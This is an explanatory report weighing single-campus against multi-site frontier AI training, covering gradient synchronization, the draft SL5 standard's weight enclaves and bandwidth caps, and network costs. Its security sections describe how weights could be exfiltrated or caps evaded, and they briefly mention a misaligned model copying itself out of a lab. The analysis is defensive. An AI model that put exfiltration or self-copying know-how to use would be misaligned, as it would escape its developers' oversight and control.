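# Whether Security Justifies Confining Frontier AI Training to One Campus Despite Power Limits

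## What a training campus is and why the number of sites matters

A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models of its time. Developers run it on accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI. They usually house these chips on one campus, a single site with one or more data center buildings inside one guarded perimeter. The run produces the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone who copies the weights has the model.

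Growing power demand is making it hard to keep frontier training on a single campus. The research group Epoch AI projected that this demand would grow 2.2 to 2.9 times a year, which would put the largest runs at 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. (A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt.) Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reported that such clusters were already outgrowing single data centers. Shah and Blier (2026), in *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network*, also cite permitting as an obstacle, though they work for a network provider and have an interest in the answer. The obvious remedy is to build several sites and network them so that they can work on the same run.

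Security, however, is a reason to keep training on one campus. The strictest proposal so far, the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), would keep each group of systems that can read the most sensitive weights inside one facility and forbid network links between such groups. A lab that followed it would probably have to limit each of its biggest training runs to what one campus could power. Whether this single-campus limit is worth accepting depends a good deal on what travels between the chips during training.

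### One training step

A language model learns by predicting text. In each training step, software feeds the model a batch of data, measures the error in its predictions, and calculates in which direction and how strongly to change each weight to reduce that error. This list of corrections, called the gradient, has one number for each weight, so it contains as many numbers as the model itself. The software then adjusts the weights and starts the next batch.

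No single chip could get through a frontier-sized batch in a useful time, so developers share the batch out. The standard method is data parallelism, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) defines as follows: each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, processes its own part of the data and computes its own gradient. The groups then exchange gradients, average them and apply the average to every copy. With K groups and equal shares of data, the simplest form of the update is

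w_new = w_old − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / K

Here w is the list of weights, each g is the gradient from one group, and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the change. Real runs use more complex update rules, but they still begin by combining the gradients. All the copies start the step identical and receive the same correction, so they are still identical at the end. Together, the K groups produce the same result as one enormous machine would.

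The exchange in the middle is gradient synchronization, and in ordinary training it happens after every batch. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical run with 10 gigawatts of facility power (power for whole sites, including cooling). The model has 72 trillion weights, and each batch holds 1.1 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The run takes about 1.8 million steps, one per batch, so finishing in 100 days requires a step every 4.8 seconds. At the end of each step, every site would have to pass about 1.1 petabits, over a million gigabits, to its neighbor.

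Chips that have finished their share sit idle until the exchange is over, unless engineers overlap computation with the exchange. In an example from *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, a batch takes four seconds to process and synchronization takes one more, so a fifth of the training time is spent waiting. The wait is tolerable within a data center because the links are so fast. Shah and Blier give 400 gigabits per second or more between machines, with delays of a few microseconds. Between cities, the delay rises to tens or hundreds of milliseconds and capacity is scarce. They calculate that a model with a trillion one-byte weights would need links of roughly ten terabits per second just to exchange full updates once a second. Developers have therefore preferred to put everything in one building, as *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) also explains.

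### Why every site holds the whole model

If the groups of chips sit in different towns, each group still has to run its data through the complete model to compute its gradient. Each site in an ordinary synchronous training run therefore holds all the weights. A run across five campuses keeps five full copies, each updated every few seconds. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers in this way. Its Gemini report, quoted in *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, describes splitting the model among the chips within each large pod and the data between pods.

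The extra copies make a security team's job harder. The research organization RAND (2024), in its report on securing model weights, lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data as a way for thieves to bypass an otherwise strong defense. The danger includes forgotten copies, such as leftover checkpoints (snapshots that a training run saves so it can restart after a failure).

The link itself is the other worry. Since a gradient is about as large as the model, a connection that can carry a gradient in a fraction of a second can carry the stolen weights in roughly the same time. One of the defenses that RAND recommends against state attackers is a hardware cap on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so that copying them out would take impractically long. A synchronous training link needs the opposite. (RAND's experts argued heatedly over these caps, with some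 calling them extremely useful and others calling them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work.)

A developer can split the model between sites instead of the data, so that no site holds all of it. Microsoft's "AI superfactory" does this, according to *PowerScale* (2026). But this makes the sites more dependent on each other, since each needs the others' intermediate results to finish a step. The *PowerScale* design uses data parallelism instead because it copes better with long delays and unsteady power. It is also unclear how much security splitting the model adds, and RAND treats the value of partial weights to a thief as an open question. In low-communication training, each site works alone for many steps and exchanges updates only occasionally. This greatly reduces traffic between sites, but every site still has its own full copy of the model.

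### Pretraining is only part of the work

The step described above is part of pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. Labs also use their chips for at least three other kinds of work, which place quite different demands on the network.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a task, software scores them, and a training system changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The machines that generate attempts don't compute gradients. They periodically fetch new weights from the trainer and send back text and scores, which are much smaller. *TensorHub* (2026) reports a test of this arrangement across two data centers, with 16 chips training a model of 9 billion weights and 8 chips generating attempts. When every generating machine fetched its weights over the link between the data centers, each chip waited 7.8 seconds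 in a 68-second step. When one machine fetched them and the others copied from it locally, the step fell to 60 seconds. Frontier models are far larger, so the timings won't carry over directly, but the pattern probably will. Reinforcement learning needs much less bandwidth between sites than synchronous pretraining does, but every site that generates attempts still holds a complete, current copy of the weights.

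Epoch AI expects much of the computing on a future 10-gigawatt cluster to go to reinforcement learning and producing synthetic training data, both of which are easier to spread across sites than pretraining. It modeled pure pretraining as the worst case.

Only some research experiments need the frontier weights. Testing a new training method on a small model doesn't, so it can be done at a separate site with no link to the main run. Fine-tuning the frontier model or studying its internal workings does. The results of experiments are also worth stealing, and no choice of campus makes them as easy to protect as weights. A later RAND report points out that weights can be kept in one central place, while research insights are scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

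Engineers call serving a model to users inference. Running a model requires direct access to the values of its weights, as Anthropic explains in a paper on confidential inference, so a data center that answers customers' requests has to hold the weights in usable form. These sites don't need to exchange gradients with one another, and each can work from a copy delivered once, but they do need a connection to the outside world. A lab that trains in one place and serves the same model from a dozen others has weights in thirteen places. Confining training to one campus therefore protects the newest model only while the lab keeps it from customers, unless the lab also secures the serving sites.

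### What security is supposed to protect

Security engineers usually divide their job into three parts. Confidentiality means nobody steals the protected material, integrity means nobody tampers with it, and availability means the system keeps working when its owner needs it. For an AI data center, the corresponding failures would be a stolen model, poisoned training data, and a power cut that stops a training run. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, discusses threats of each kind. It also notes that hardware fails daily at this scale, and that even without an attacker, one failed machine can set off a cascade that halts a run of several weeks.

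In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the task force behind the draft standard, argued that sabotage becomes a greater concern than theft once rival countries have models of similar quality, although theft gets most of the attention. A country that has already caught up has less reason to steal and more reason to slow its competitor down, perhaps with damage too gradual to notice. This complicates the case for one site, because confining training to a single campus reduces the number of places to steal from but leaves no other campus where training could continue after a disaster.

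The usual measure of protection is a scale of five security levels that RAND proposed after interviewing about thirty experts. A system at Security Level 1 can probably stop amateurs. Level 2 stops most opportunistic attempts by professional hackers, and Level 3 stops criminal syndicates and rogue employees. Level 4 is meant to stop most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, of the kind that top cyber nations can mount more than a hundred times a year. Security Level 5 (SL5) could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the most capable states, but RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving it was not yet possible. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier labs were finishing Level 2 and working toward Level 3. The scale measures only resistance to theft of weights, so a high level is little evidence of protection against sabotage or outages. RAND's experts also disagreed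 about the upper end of the scale. Some thought the Level 3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state attackers.

### What an air gap cuts off

RAND's version of Level 5 relies on an air gap, meaning that the protected system has no network connection to the outside. Except when a model is in production use, its weights would sit on an isolated network, with strict rules to prevent even authorized staff from carrying large amounts of data out of the room. An intruder on the internet would then have no direct path to the weights. RAND made the exception for production use because customers couldn't reach a model on an isolated network either. For the same reason, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a lab could keep serving a model at Level 5.

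An air gap still leaves several security risks. Employees walk in and out, and replacement parts and training data must be brought in, with the data often carried on USB drives. RAND cites a survey that found 17 families of malicious software, all with suspected state links, that had used USB devices to reach isolated networks over 15 years. An air gap can also fail by accident. One of RAND's experts said that automated tests on classified US networks detected unintended communication with the outside about 300 times a year. An isolated campus also still depends on its power supply and cooling, so isolation does little for availability.

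An air gap and a single site are separate choices, though people sometimes confuse them. A lab can lay private, encrypted fiber between two of its own campuses and treat the pair as one isolated network. The draft SL5 standard permits this for its wider network, but not for the systems that read the weights. The dispute is therefore about linking those systems across campuses, and there are three main positions on it.

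Supporters of a single campus would train the most sensitive models at one hardened site and accept whatever power it can get. Supporters of linked sites would connect campuses by network to use the extra power, and protect those connections as well as possible. A compromise would divide the work among isolated sites, give each a job it can do alone, and move model weights between them only rarely, on encrypted drives.

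Choosing among these options depends on four questions. The first is how much power one campus can get. If it can get 10 gigawatts, most of the conflict between security and power goes away. The second is whether anyone can protect a long-distance link from a determined state. The third is whether a single site is safer than several, counting destruction as well as theft. The fourth is what a lab loses by limiting itself to one campus while its rivals do not.

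## The case for one hardened campus

The first argument for a single campus is that it leaves a lab less to guard. A lab that trains across five campuses has five fences, five sets of staff and contractors, and five full copies of the weights. It also depends on cables that run for many miles through land other people control. Training on one campus leaves one fence and one main copy of the weights to protect, and keeps the cables that carry gradients on the lab's property.

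Several known ways of stealing weights get easier as the number of sites grows. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which proposes a US government security program, reprints RAND's catalog of these methods. The catalog includes poorly protected extra copies, devices in other locations, wiretaps, and vendors with access to information. Spies can also bribe or blackmail employees or get their own people hired, and each new site brings new contractors they could target.

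Part of this advantage is smaller than it looks, because a five-gigawatt campus probably needs about as many technicians to replace failed chips as five one-gigawatt campuses. But with one campus, the lab avoids hardening each site separately, which is a large job at this level of security and another chance to make mistakes. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues would require every system with access to protected information to be inside a sealed, windowless enclosure with radio shielding, modeled on the rooms where US agencies handle sensitive intelligence. Every entrance would have two sets of interlocking doors. Only people with the highest of five clearance levels could enter without an escort, and even they would have to go in pairs. Where sensitive material is kept in the open, guards would have five minutes to respond to an alarm.

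Training on one campus also keeps the traffic between machines behind the fence, whereas linked sites send it across the country. This matters because the traffic is hard to inspect. Conventional data centers rely heavily on inspecting what crosses their boundary, but most traffic in a training cluster is internal, and according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), its volume makes the usual inspection tools much less useful. The same report warns, however, that an intruder who takes over the systems that manage the machines can spread through the whole cluster, and a single fence does nothing to stop this.

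### The draft standard and the attacker it assumes

The most detailed plan for this kind of isolation comes from the SL5 Task Force, which began work in March 2025. Thiergart and Philip Reiner lead the task force, which is a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart described a group of around 40 people. When the draft came out in March 2026, the technical side alone had 100 members, including security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data center operators.

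Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. The attacker spends years and up to $1 billion on the operation, and can use state infrastructure and access that took decades to build. Trusting any one defense against such an attacker would be reckless, so the draft includes some measures that should still work after others have failed. The main ones limit where weights can be kept and how fast they can leave.

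The authors are considering a lab that is close to fully automating AI research. They argue that at this stage a frontier model is worth more for research inside the lab than for answering customers' queries. A lab that reserved its best model for its own research could keep it in one place, so serving sites would no longer be a difficulty.

The rules apply only to "covered models", those that pass capability thresholds set by the lab itself. A lab could follow the draft and still train its less capable models across several cities. But it would probably have to decide where to train a model before the run began, since the model could cross a threshold partway through training, when every site already had a full copy.

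Besides theft by outsiders, Thiergart and colleagues want to guard against a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out of the lab. Version 0.1 has no measures designed specifically for this, but a limit on outgoing data would hinder such a model as much as it would hinder a spy.

### Weight Enclaves

The draft describes two networks, one inside the other. The outer one, the SL5 Network, is air-gapped. Staff work on it, lower-risk models run on it, and covered models can test research ideas there in confined environments. The inner one consists of the Weight Enclaves, which contain every system that reads the covered weights directly. Training, fine-tuning, inference and research into the model's internal workings all happen there.

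This division is practical because most uses of a model don't require flexible access to its full weights, as RAND observed in its 2024 report. A lab can therefore put the weights behind interfaces that resist copying. A researcher outside the enclave can then send the model a question and get an answer without being able to open the weights file.

Enclaves can run only software that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed. The draft also bans interactive coding inside them, so a researcher can't sit down at a terminal and try things out on the live model. Three further rules concern location and connections:

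- Each Weight Enclave must sit in a single physical facility.
- A lab may have enclaves at different facilities, but may not connect them directly by network.
- Hardware must cap the rate at which data leaves an enclave. Anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media.

The ban on direct connections closes a loophole. If a lab capped every exit from an enclave except a fast link to a second enclave, that link would be the best target, because a thief who controlled it could ignore the cap.

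### Why the cap stops thieves and training runs alike

Thiergart and colleagues don't give a figure for the cap. They leave each lab to set it according to the size of its model and the threats it expects, so any calculation needs assumed numbers. Suppose a model has one trillion weights and stores each in two bytes. It then takes up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Suppose also that the lab caps outgoing data at one megabit (a million bits) per second, which is far slower than an ordinary home connection. The time needed to copy the weights is

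T = S / C = 16,000,000,000,000 bits / 1,000,000 bits per second = 16,000,000 seconds

or about 185 days. Here S is the size of the model and C is the cap. The thief would also need the entire outgoing channel for those six months, leaving no room for the lab's own traffic, which somebody ought to notice. Since hardware enforces the limit, taking over every computer in the enclave wouldn't speed things up.

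A thief could shrink the file first. Storing each weight in four bits instead of sixteen damages the model somewhat, but it cuts the copy to 500 gigabytes and the time to 46 days. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* gives a range of hundreds of gigabytes or more for frontier weights, which includes this smaller copy. A lab should therefore set its cap for the smallest version of the model worth stealing. Larger models are easier to protect this way because they take longer to copy. At one megabit per second, a full copy of the 72 trillion weights in Epoch AI's hypothetical run would take more than 35 years.

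Model weights are unusually easy to defend because they are so large. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank study with input from 21 experts, notes that nobody can memorize terabytes of numbers or pass them on in conversation, and that moving that much data out unnoticed is hard.

If the lab trained this model at two sites under the same cap, each site would need 185 days to send its gradient to the other after each step, because a gradient stored in two-byte numbers is as large as the model. A run of a million steps would take about half a million years.

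A looser cap doesn't solve the problem, because it speeds up theft as much as it speeds up the exchange. The table gives the time for a range of caps and the amount of text that could leave the enclave, assuming four bytes per token.

| Cap on outgoing data | Time to copy the weights, or to send one gradient | Text that fits under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 31,000 tokens per second |
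| 10 megabits per second | 19 days | 310,000 tokens per second |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 3.1 million tokens per second |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 31 million tokens per second |
| 3.2 terabits per second | 5 seconds | 100 billion tokens per second |

The last row shows the bandwidth ordinary training would need if each step took five seconds and the sites could spend all of that time exchanging updates. Low-communication training needs much less. If the sites exchanged updates once every 500 steps and compressed each number to a quarter of its size, they would need 1.6 gigabits per second, but at that speed the full weights could still leave in under three hours. Spreading reinforcement learning across sites has the same problem because it requires regular transfers of the complete weights.

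An estimate made for a different purpose supports the same conclusion. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a design that leaves chips enough bandwidth for inference but makes it hard to train a frontier model on them. Lucid estimates that these limits would make training at least 350 times less efficient with decentralized methods, and probably at least 1,000 times less efficient with standard ones. The figures don't transfer to whole campuses, because Lucid's limits apply to small pods of chips. But the reason is the same as in the table, because training exchanges gradients, which are far larger than the text that inference sends.

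### Where the cap might fail

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the cap depends mainly on the model being much larger than the output that needs to leave the enclave. This surely holds for a lab with a few hundred researchers asking questions. It is less certain for the lab they have in mind, where AI does most of the research.

Suppose 100,000 copies of the model are working at once and each writes 50 tokens per second. Together they produce 160 megabits per second. A cap high enough to let all of that out would also let an attacker steal the whole model in about 28 hours. The draft suggests that the lab could reduce this traffic by deleting the model's intermediate reasoning and releasing only its conclusions, or by sending out high-level plans for weaker models on the outer network to carry out. If only one token in twenty had to leave, the cap could drop to eight megabits per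 second and theft would take 23 days. That is much better, but an attacker willing to spend years could still succeed unless the lab's monitoring caught the theft within about three weeks.

The cap also does not protect small secrets. RAND's later report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, points out that a few lines of code or a glimpse of a screen can give away some research ideas. A ten-kilobyte file would pass through even the one-megabit cap in less than a tenth of a second. The draft counts research and software among the assets that need protection, but for small secrets it has to rely on vetting and monitoring staff and restricting who knows what. Training on one campus helps only modestly, because the researchers may well work elsewhere.

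The bandwidth cap limits only theft over the network. Once the network is too slow to be useful, a thief's best remaining route is probably to carry the data out on a two-terabyte drive, which fits in a pocket. The guards, the interlocking doors and the rule about working in pairs then matter more, which strengthens the argument for having fewer entrances.

### What the draft leaves open

In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues allow enclaves at several sites and let the outer SL5 Network reach other data centers and even remote offices (they mention San Francisco). But a lab can't run one ordinary training job across its enclaves.

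The draft's "single physical facility" seems to allow more than one building. Enclave traffic can run between buildings if it goes through a protected distribution system, which is hardened conduit with alarms. US government practice for secure rooms requires this only for unencrypted traffic, but the draft requires it for encrypted traffic too. The draft describes the method as suited to nearby connections. It never defines "facility", but a campus whose buildings are joined by guarded conduit looks compatible with the rule, which greatly affects how much power one enclave could use. The draft also leaves open whether an enclave needs its own building or just a separate room or rack.

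The authors are unsure about the restriction. They list as an open question whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. They acknowledge that if nobody can, the rule on physical media might make training across distant sites impossible. They ask for evidence on the links and for ideas for training without them, and offer a suggestion they call speculative, reinforcement learning with updates exchanged daily on physical drives.

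The only update so far kept the single-facility rule in *Security Architecture Overview* and the question about long-distance links in *Open Questions*. *About* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) dates the current text to June 4, 2026 and still numbers it 0.1, and no later version appears to have followed.

### Who wants this isolation, and when

The draft's acknowledgments name the security chief of OpenAI, a deputy security chief of Anthropic, and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency. Thiergart and colleagues state that the people named contributed to the work but don't necessarily endorse everything in it, so the list doesn't show that they all support the single-campus limit. The draft names no lab that has promised to adopt the rule.

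Even the task force doesn't ask labs to isolate their models now. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes its mission as creating the option for a US lab to activate SL5 within three to six months of choosing to. The draft allows six months. Nevo, who worked on RAND's 2024 report, also wants to create the option without using it immediately. He proposes starting with small government pilot facilities that would run models but not pretrain them, then building full-scale secure data centers for tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these and run them in partnership with companies. Nevo doubts that companies would do this alone, because a lab that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't, and because other people would suffer much of the harm from a theft.

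RAND's later report *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that developers could build SL5 facilities for running finished models today with proven technology, including devices that let data flow in only one direction. But it recommends these facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because fixed software, limited connections and restricted entry make them awkward for most other work. Fixed software would be especially difficult at a training site, where engineers change the code all the time.

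Most of the practical objections are about this loss of flexibility. Some of RAND's experts opposed bandwidth caps for this reason, and RAND concedes in its report on research insights that the higher security levels substantially restrict ordinary research practices. The ban on interactive coding would probably most hurt the study of models' internal workings, where much of the work is exploratory. At a workshop held by NIST (2026) in July, where Thiergart presented the draft, an Amazon Web Services speaker gave a talk titled "Can AI live in the Walled Garden?" There is no official answer yet. NIST's own draft on AI data centers, by Guo and Tomlinson, was open for comment until late September. IAPS proposes that governments phase in a standard, starting with current best practice and working up to defenses against states.

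A more basic objection is that confining training to one campus isn't enough to reach SL5. According to Thiergart and colleagues, current commercial AI chips fall short of the hardware requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on a separate processor to keep their memory isolated, and chipmakers don't design the protections on commercial chips to withstand physical attack. It is also unclear whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. Nevo judges that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. A lab that moved everything to one campus now would lose computing power and still be vulnerable through its chips and staff.

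Some of these gaps may close only after labs need them closed. The task force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, while the draft notes that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on the default path, labs will probably reach automated research before SL5.

Nevo argues that developing the option needn't slow AI progress. This seems right for better encryption or staff vetting, which a lab can prepare and leave unused. It seems less true of the single-facility rule. A lab with chips spread across five cities could disconnect them in an afternoon, but it couldn't move them all to one campus in six months, because that campus would need enough buildings and power to run them. Until the lab activated SL5, it could use a large hardened campus as one of several linked sites, so the campus wouldn't sit idle. But it would have to choose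 the campus and secure its power years before knowing whether it would ever cut the links.

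## The case for linking several sites

Supporters' first argument for linked sites is that they make it easier to get enough electricity. A 10-gigawatt campus would draw more power from the grid at one location than the largest US power plant produces. A lab could instead split that load among twenty sites of 500 megawatts each, and a utility that would refuse the whole load may agree to supply a twentieth of it.

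Microsoft says in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that it put its second large training campus hundreds of miles from its first because the availability of land and power made it necessary to spread the work out. In Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Azure CTO claims distribution of AI training is needed*, Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, had already called training across data centers inevitable, though he expected that the sites would have to be fairly close together.

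Microsoft sells computing on these sites, so it has a reason to promote them. Epoch AI has no such reason, and in 2025 it published the full calculations behind its hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run.

### A 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites

Epoch AI began with gas power plants that sit idle most of the time because utilities keep them for the few hours when demand peaks. It picked 23 such plants in the eastern US, each with at least 300 megawatts to spare, and imagined a data center next to each. The best of these plants, Rock Springs in Maryland, has almost 800 megawatts to spare because it generates only about 2% of what it could in a year.

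The listed capacities add up to 10,031 megawatts, so losing even the smallest plant would take the total below 10 gigawatts. Georgia and New Jersey each have two plants within about a kilometer of each other, so 21 locations would be a fairer count. Neither point matters much, because Epoch AI uses the plants only as a rough guide to where there might be power and doubts that these particular plants would be available.

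A rack of 72 NVIDIA chips draws 132 kilowatts. Epoch AI adds 10% for other computing equipment and then 35% for cooling and electrical losses, bringing the total to about 196 kilowatts. Ten gigawatts would therefore power about 51,000 racks, or 3.7 million chips. Running for 100 days at 30% of their peak speed, these chips would perform about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, 100 times the computation used to train xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run at the time.

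Next, Epoch AI chose a model big enough to use all this computation. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion weights but uses only 4 trillion of them on any one token, as is common in current designs, and it trains on 2,000 trillion tokens:

6 × 4 trillion × 2,000 trillion = 4.8 × 10²⁸ operations

This choice makes the networking harder. The chips do only as much computing as a 4-trillion-weight model requires, but the sites have to exchange corrections for all 72 trillion weights. For the same amount of computing, a model that used every weight on every token would need to exchange only one-eighteenth as much data.

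Larger batches leave more time for each exchange because training takes fewer steps. But beyond the critical batch size, adding more data to a batch hardly improves the correction it produces. Epoch AI estimated this size at 1.1 billion tokens by extrapolating from a published finding that it rises with roughly the square root of the amount of training data. At that size, training on 2,000 trillion tokens in 100 days takes the 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each mentioned earlier.

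Epoch AI wanted the exchange of data between sites to add no more than 5% to training time, which leaves about a quarter of a second per step.

### Fitting the exchange into a quarter of a second

The 23 sites form a ring 4,800 kilometers long. To add up the sites' gradients, Epoch AI splits the gradient into 23 pieces. For each piece, running totals travel in both directions around the ring, and each site adds its own numbers as the total passes through. The two totals meet on the far side, and the finished sum travels back the same way. All the pieces move at once, each from a different starting point, so every cable stays busy. Sending everything to one site would be simpler, but it would overload the cables into that site and leave the others idle. A full exchange takes about as long as one trip around the ring, plus the time to send one gradient's worth of data through each link.

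Light takes five microseconds to cover a kilometer of optical fiber, so a trip around the ring takes 24 milliseconds. The equipment at each site adds 28 microseconds, or less than a millisecond across all sites.

Transmitting the data takes much longer than the signal's travel time. Epoch AI assumes each link can carry 6 petabits per second in each direction. At that rate, sending the gradient, stored at 16 bits per weight, takes about 190 milliseconds. Adding the travel time brings each exchange to roughly 220 milliseconds. Over 1.8 million steps, the waiting adds up to 4.6 days, which is where the figure of at most 5% comes from.

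This figure is pessimistic because it is based on all 3.7 million chips being idle during the exchange. In practice, a chip calculates the corrections for the model's last layers first and can send them while it calculates the rest.

Linking the sites takes six petabits per second, thirty times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable. One pair of fibers can carry 64 colors of light at 800 gigabits per second each, so about 120 pairs are enough. The fiber costs much less than burying it. Epoch AI estimates $53,000 to bury each kilometer of cable and $6,700 for the fiber, or roughly $290 million for the ring. About 240 switches at each site add $120 million. The total is $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the data centers and another $150 billion for the racks.

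### What the result depends on

Distance matters little, since doubling the length of the ring would add only 24 milliseconds to a step of almost five seconds. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, an analysis for the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, thought the 43-millisecond round trip between the US coasts would be hard to overcome in ordinary synchronous training. They expected delay, rather than bandwidth, to be the limiting factor in the long run. Epoch AI seems to be right as long as the sites exchange data only once per step and the steps last several seconds.

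Bandwidth and batch size matter much more. Patel and colleagues considered 5 petabits per second plausible between campuses in the same region, but only 1 petabit between regions. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, said in a 2025 keynote that the company's AI network supported up to 400 terabits per second, though that figure may be for the whole network rather than one link. The table shows the worst case for Epoch AI's run at these lower speeds and with smaller batches, since it assumes that nothing overlaps.

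| Version of the design | Computing time per step | Exchange | Added training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Epoch AI drew it | 4.8 seconds | 0.22 seconds | 5% |
| Links of 1 petabit per second | 4.8 seconds | 1.2 seconds | 25% |
| Links of 400 terabits per second | 4.8 seconds | 2.9 seconds | 60% |
| Half the batch size | 2.4 seconds | 0.22 seconds | 9% |
| Batches of 63 million tokens | 0.27 seconds | 0.22 seconds | 80% |

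The last row uses the largest batch in the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024. This assumption is probably too pessimistic, since DeepSeek trained on far less data and more data allows larger batches. But the 1.1 billion figure is an extrapolation well beyond any run that Epoch AI could check. Faster cables would only partly make up for an error in that figure, because with steps of 0.27 seconds, the 24-millisecond trip alone would exceed the 5% target.

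The $410 million price looks too low, though this turns out not to matter. It covers fiber and switches but not the lasers and receivers at the ends of each link. The ring would need about 345,000 of these at 800 gigabits each, which would add $1.7 billion if they cost $5,000 apiece. Long-haul cables also need amplifiers every 60 to 100 kilometers, according to Patel and colleagues. Epoch AI leaves these out of its total and estimates that they would add less than $5 million. With 120 fiber pairs to amplify at about 60 locations, that is under $700 per pair at each location, which is hard to believe. At $20,000 per pair instead, the amplifiers would cost about $144 million.

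The whole network linking the sites would cost about $2.3 billion, or 1% of the price of the data centers and racks, so a developer that can afford the chips could also afford the network.

Epoch AI reached this result with ordinary synchronous pretraining. Low-communication methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo would make do with much thinner links.

### What developers have built

Google has the longest public record, which includes the technical report on Gemini Ultra and a statement by Thomas Kurian, the head of Google's cloud business, that Google trained Gemini across multiple sites, with several clusters at each. The sites may have been close together. Patel and colleagues describe three Google sites about 15 miles apart around Council Bluffs, Iowa, and Omaha, Nebraska, and another about 50 miles away in Lincoln. A second group was growing around Columbus, Ohio. Google's software could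 divide a synchronous run among campuses within one such region.

Epoch AI reports that Google split the training data for Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings. It guesses that there were two to four, possibly all on the same campus. If they did share a campus, the run is not a precedent for linking sites, and it might have satisfied the single-facility rule in the draft SL5 standard.

OpenAI has confirmed that it used several clusters to train GPT-4.5, released in 2025, but this doesn't establish how far apart the clusters were. A paper on power stabilization that OpenAI co-wrote describes large synchronous jobs that fill most of a data center, or several data centers on the same grid. Data centers on the same US grid can be next door to each other or a thousand miles apart.

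The best measurement over a long distance comes from NVIDIA, which trained a model with 340 billion weights on 3,072 chips, first with all the chips in one data center and then with half in Chicago and half in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers away. To reduce traffic between the cities, the software combined the gradients inside each data center, exchanged the results between the two sites, and then passed the total back to the local chips. It also split the exchange into chunks and sent them while the chips were computing.

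The two-city version ran at over 96% of the speed of the single-site one. Training used 49% of the chips' theoretical peak performance, compared with 51% at the single site.

A message took 21 milliseconds to travel between the cities and back, close to the 24 milliseconds in Epoch AI's ring, so the test is good evidence that developers can tolerate the delay. It is much weaker evidence on bandwidth, because a 16-bit gradient for this model is only about 5.4 terabits, roughly one two-hundredth of what Epoch AI's sites would exchange. Two sites are also much easier to synchronize than 23. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the result because it sells both the chips and the networking equipment, though the test seems simple enough for others to repeat.

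### Microsoft's linked campuses

Microsoft has made the largest public commitment to linked sites. The first two of its new Fairwater training campuses are in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts roughly 700 miles apart. That is much farther than Russinovich had once thought practical. Each campus is supposed to run hundreds of thousands of NVIDIA chips as a single cluster, and a private optical network connects the campuses to each other and to older Microsoft supercomputers.

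Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) reports that the company added 120,000 miles of fiber in a year. Some of the network's cables are new, and Microsoft had bought others years earlier. Microsoft keeps this fiber separate from its ordinary cloud traffic because one slow connection can stall every chip in a synchronous run.

How Microsoft uses the network is less clear. Alistair Speirs, a general manager there, describes "a network of sites supporting that one job", and Microsoft explains that each chip processes a slice of the data and shares its results with all the others. That sounds like ordinary data parallelism across both campuses. *PowerScale* says Microsoft splits the model between sites instead. According to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*, pretraining typically stays at one site, while reinforcement learning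 and other work can go elsewhere. That article is weak evidence, since it cites no clear source for the claim and its publisher used an AI model to help write it. But the arrangement would make sense, because only work that can tolerate delay would use the long link.

Microsoft has built the network, but neither of its two accounts names a model trained across both campuses, so a frontier training run across them remains unconfirmed. Atlanta began operating in October 2025, and Microsoft announced the linked system that November. Both accounts came before Microsoft finished its first Wisconsin data center in June 2026, according to the completion date in WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026).

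### Where the largest runs took place in late 2026

The clearest evidence from the second half of 2026 weakens the case for linking sites. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it described as its largest training project so far. *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, cites OpenAI's research vice president Aidan Clark as saying that pretraining used more than 100,000 chips at the company's Stargate data center in Texas. Oracle, which supplies that site, stated in November that the model was trained at its Abilene campus.

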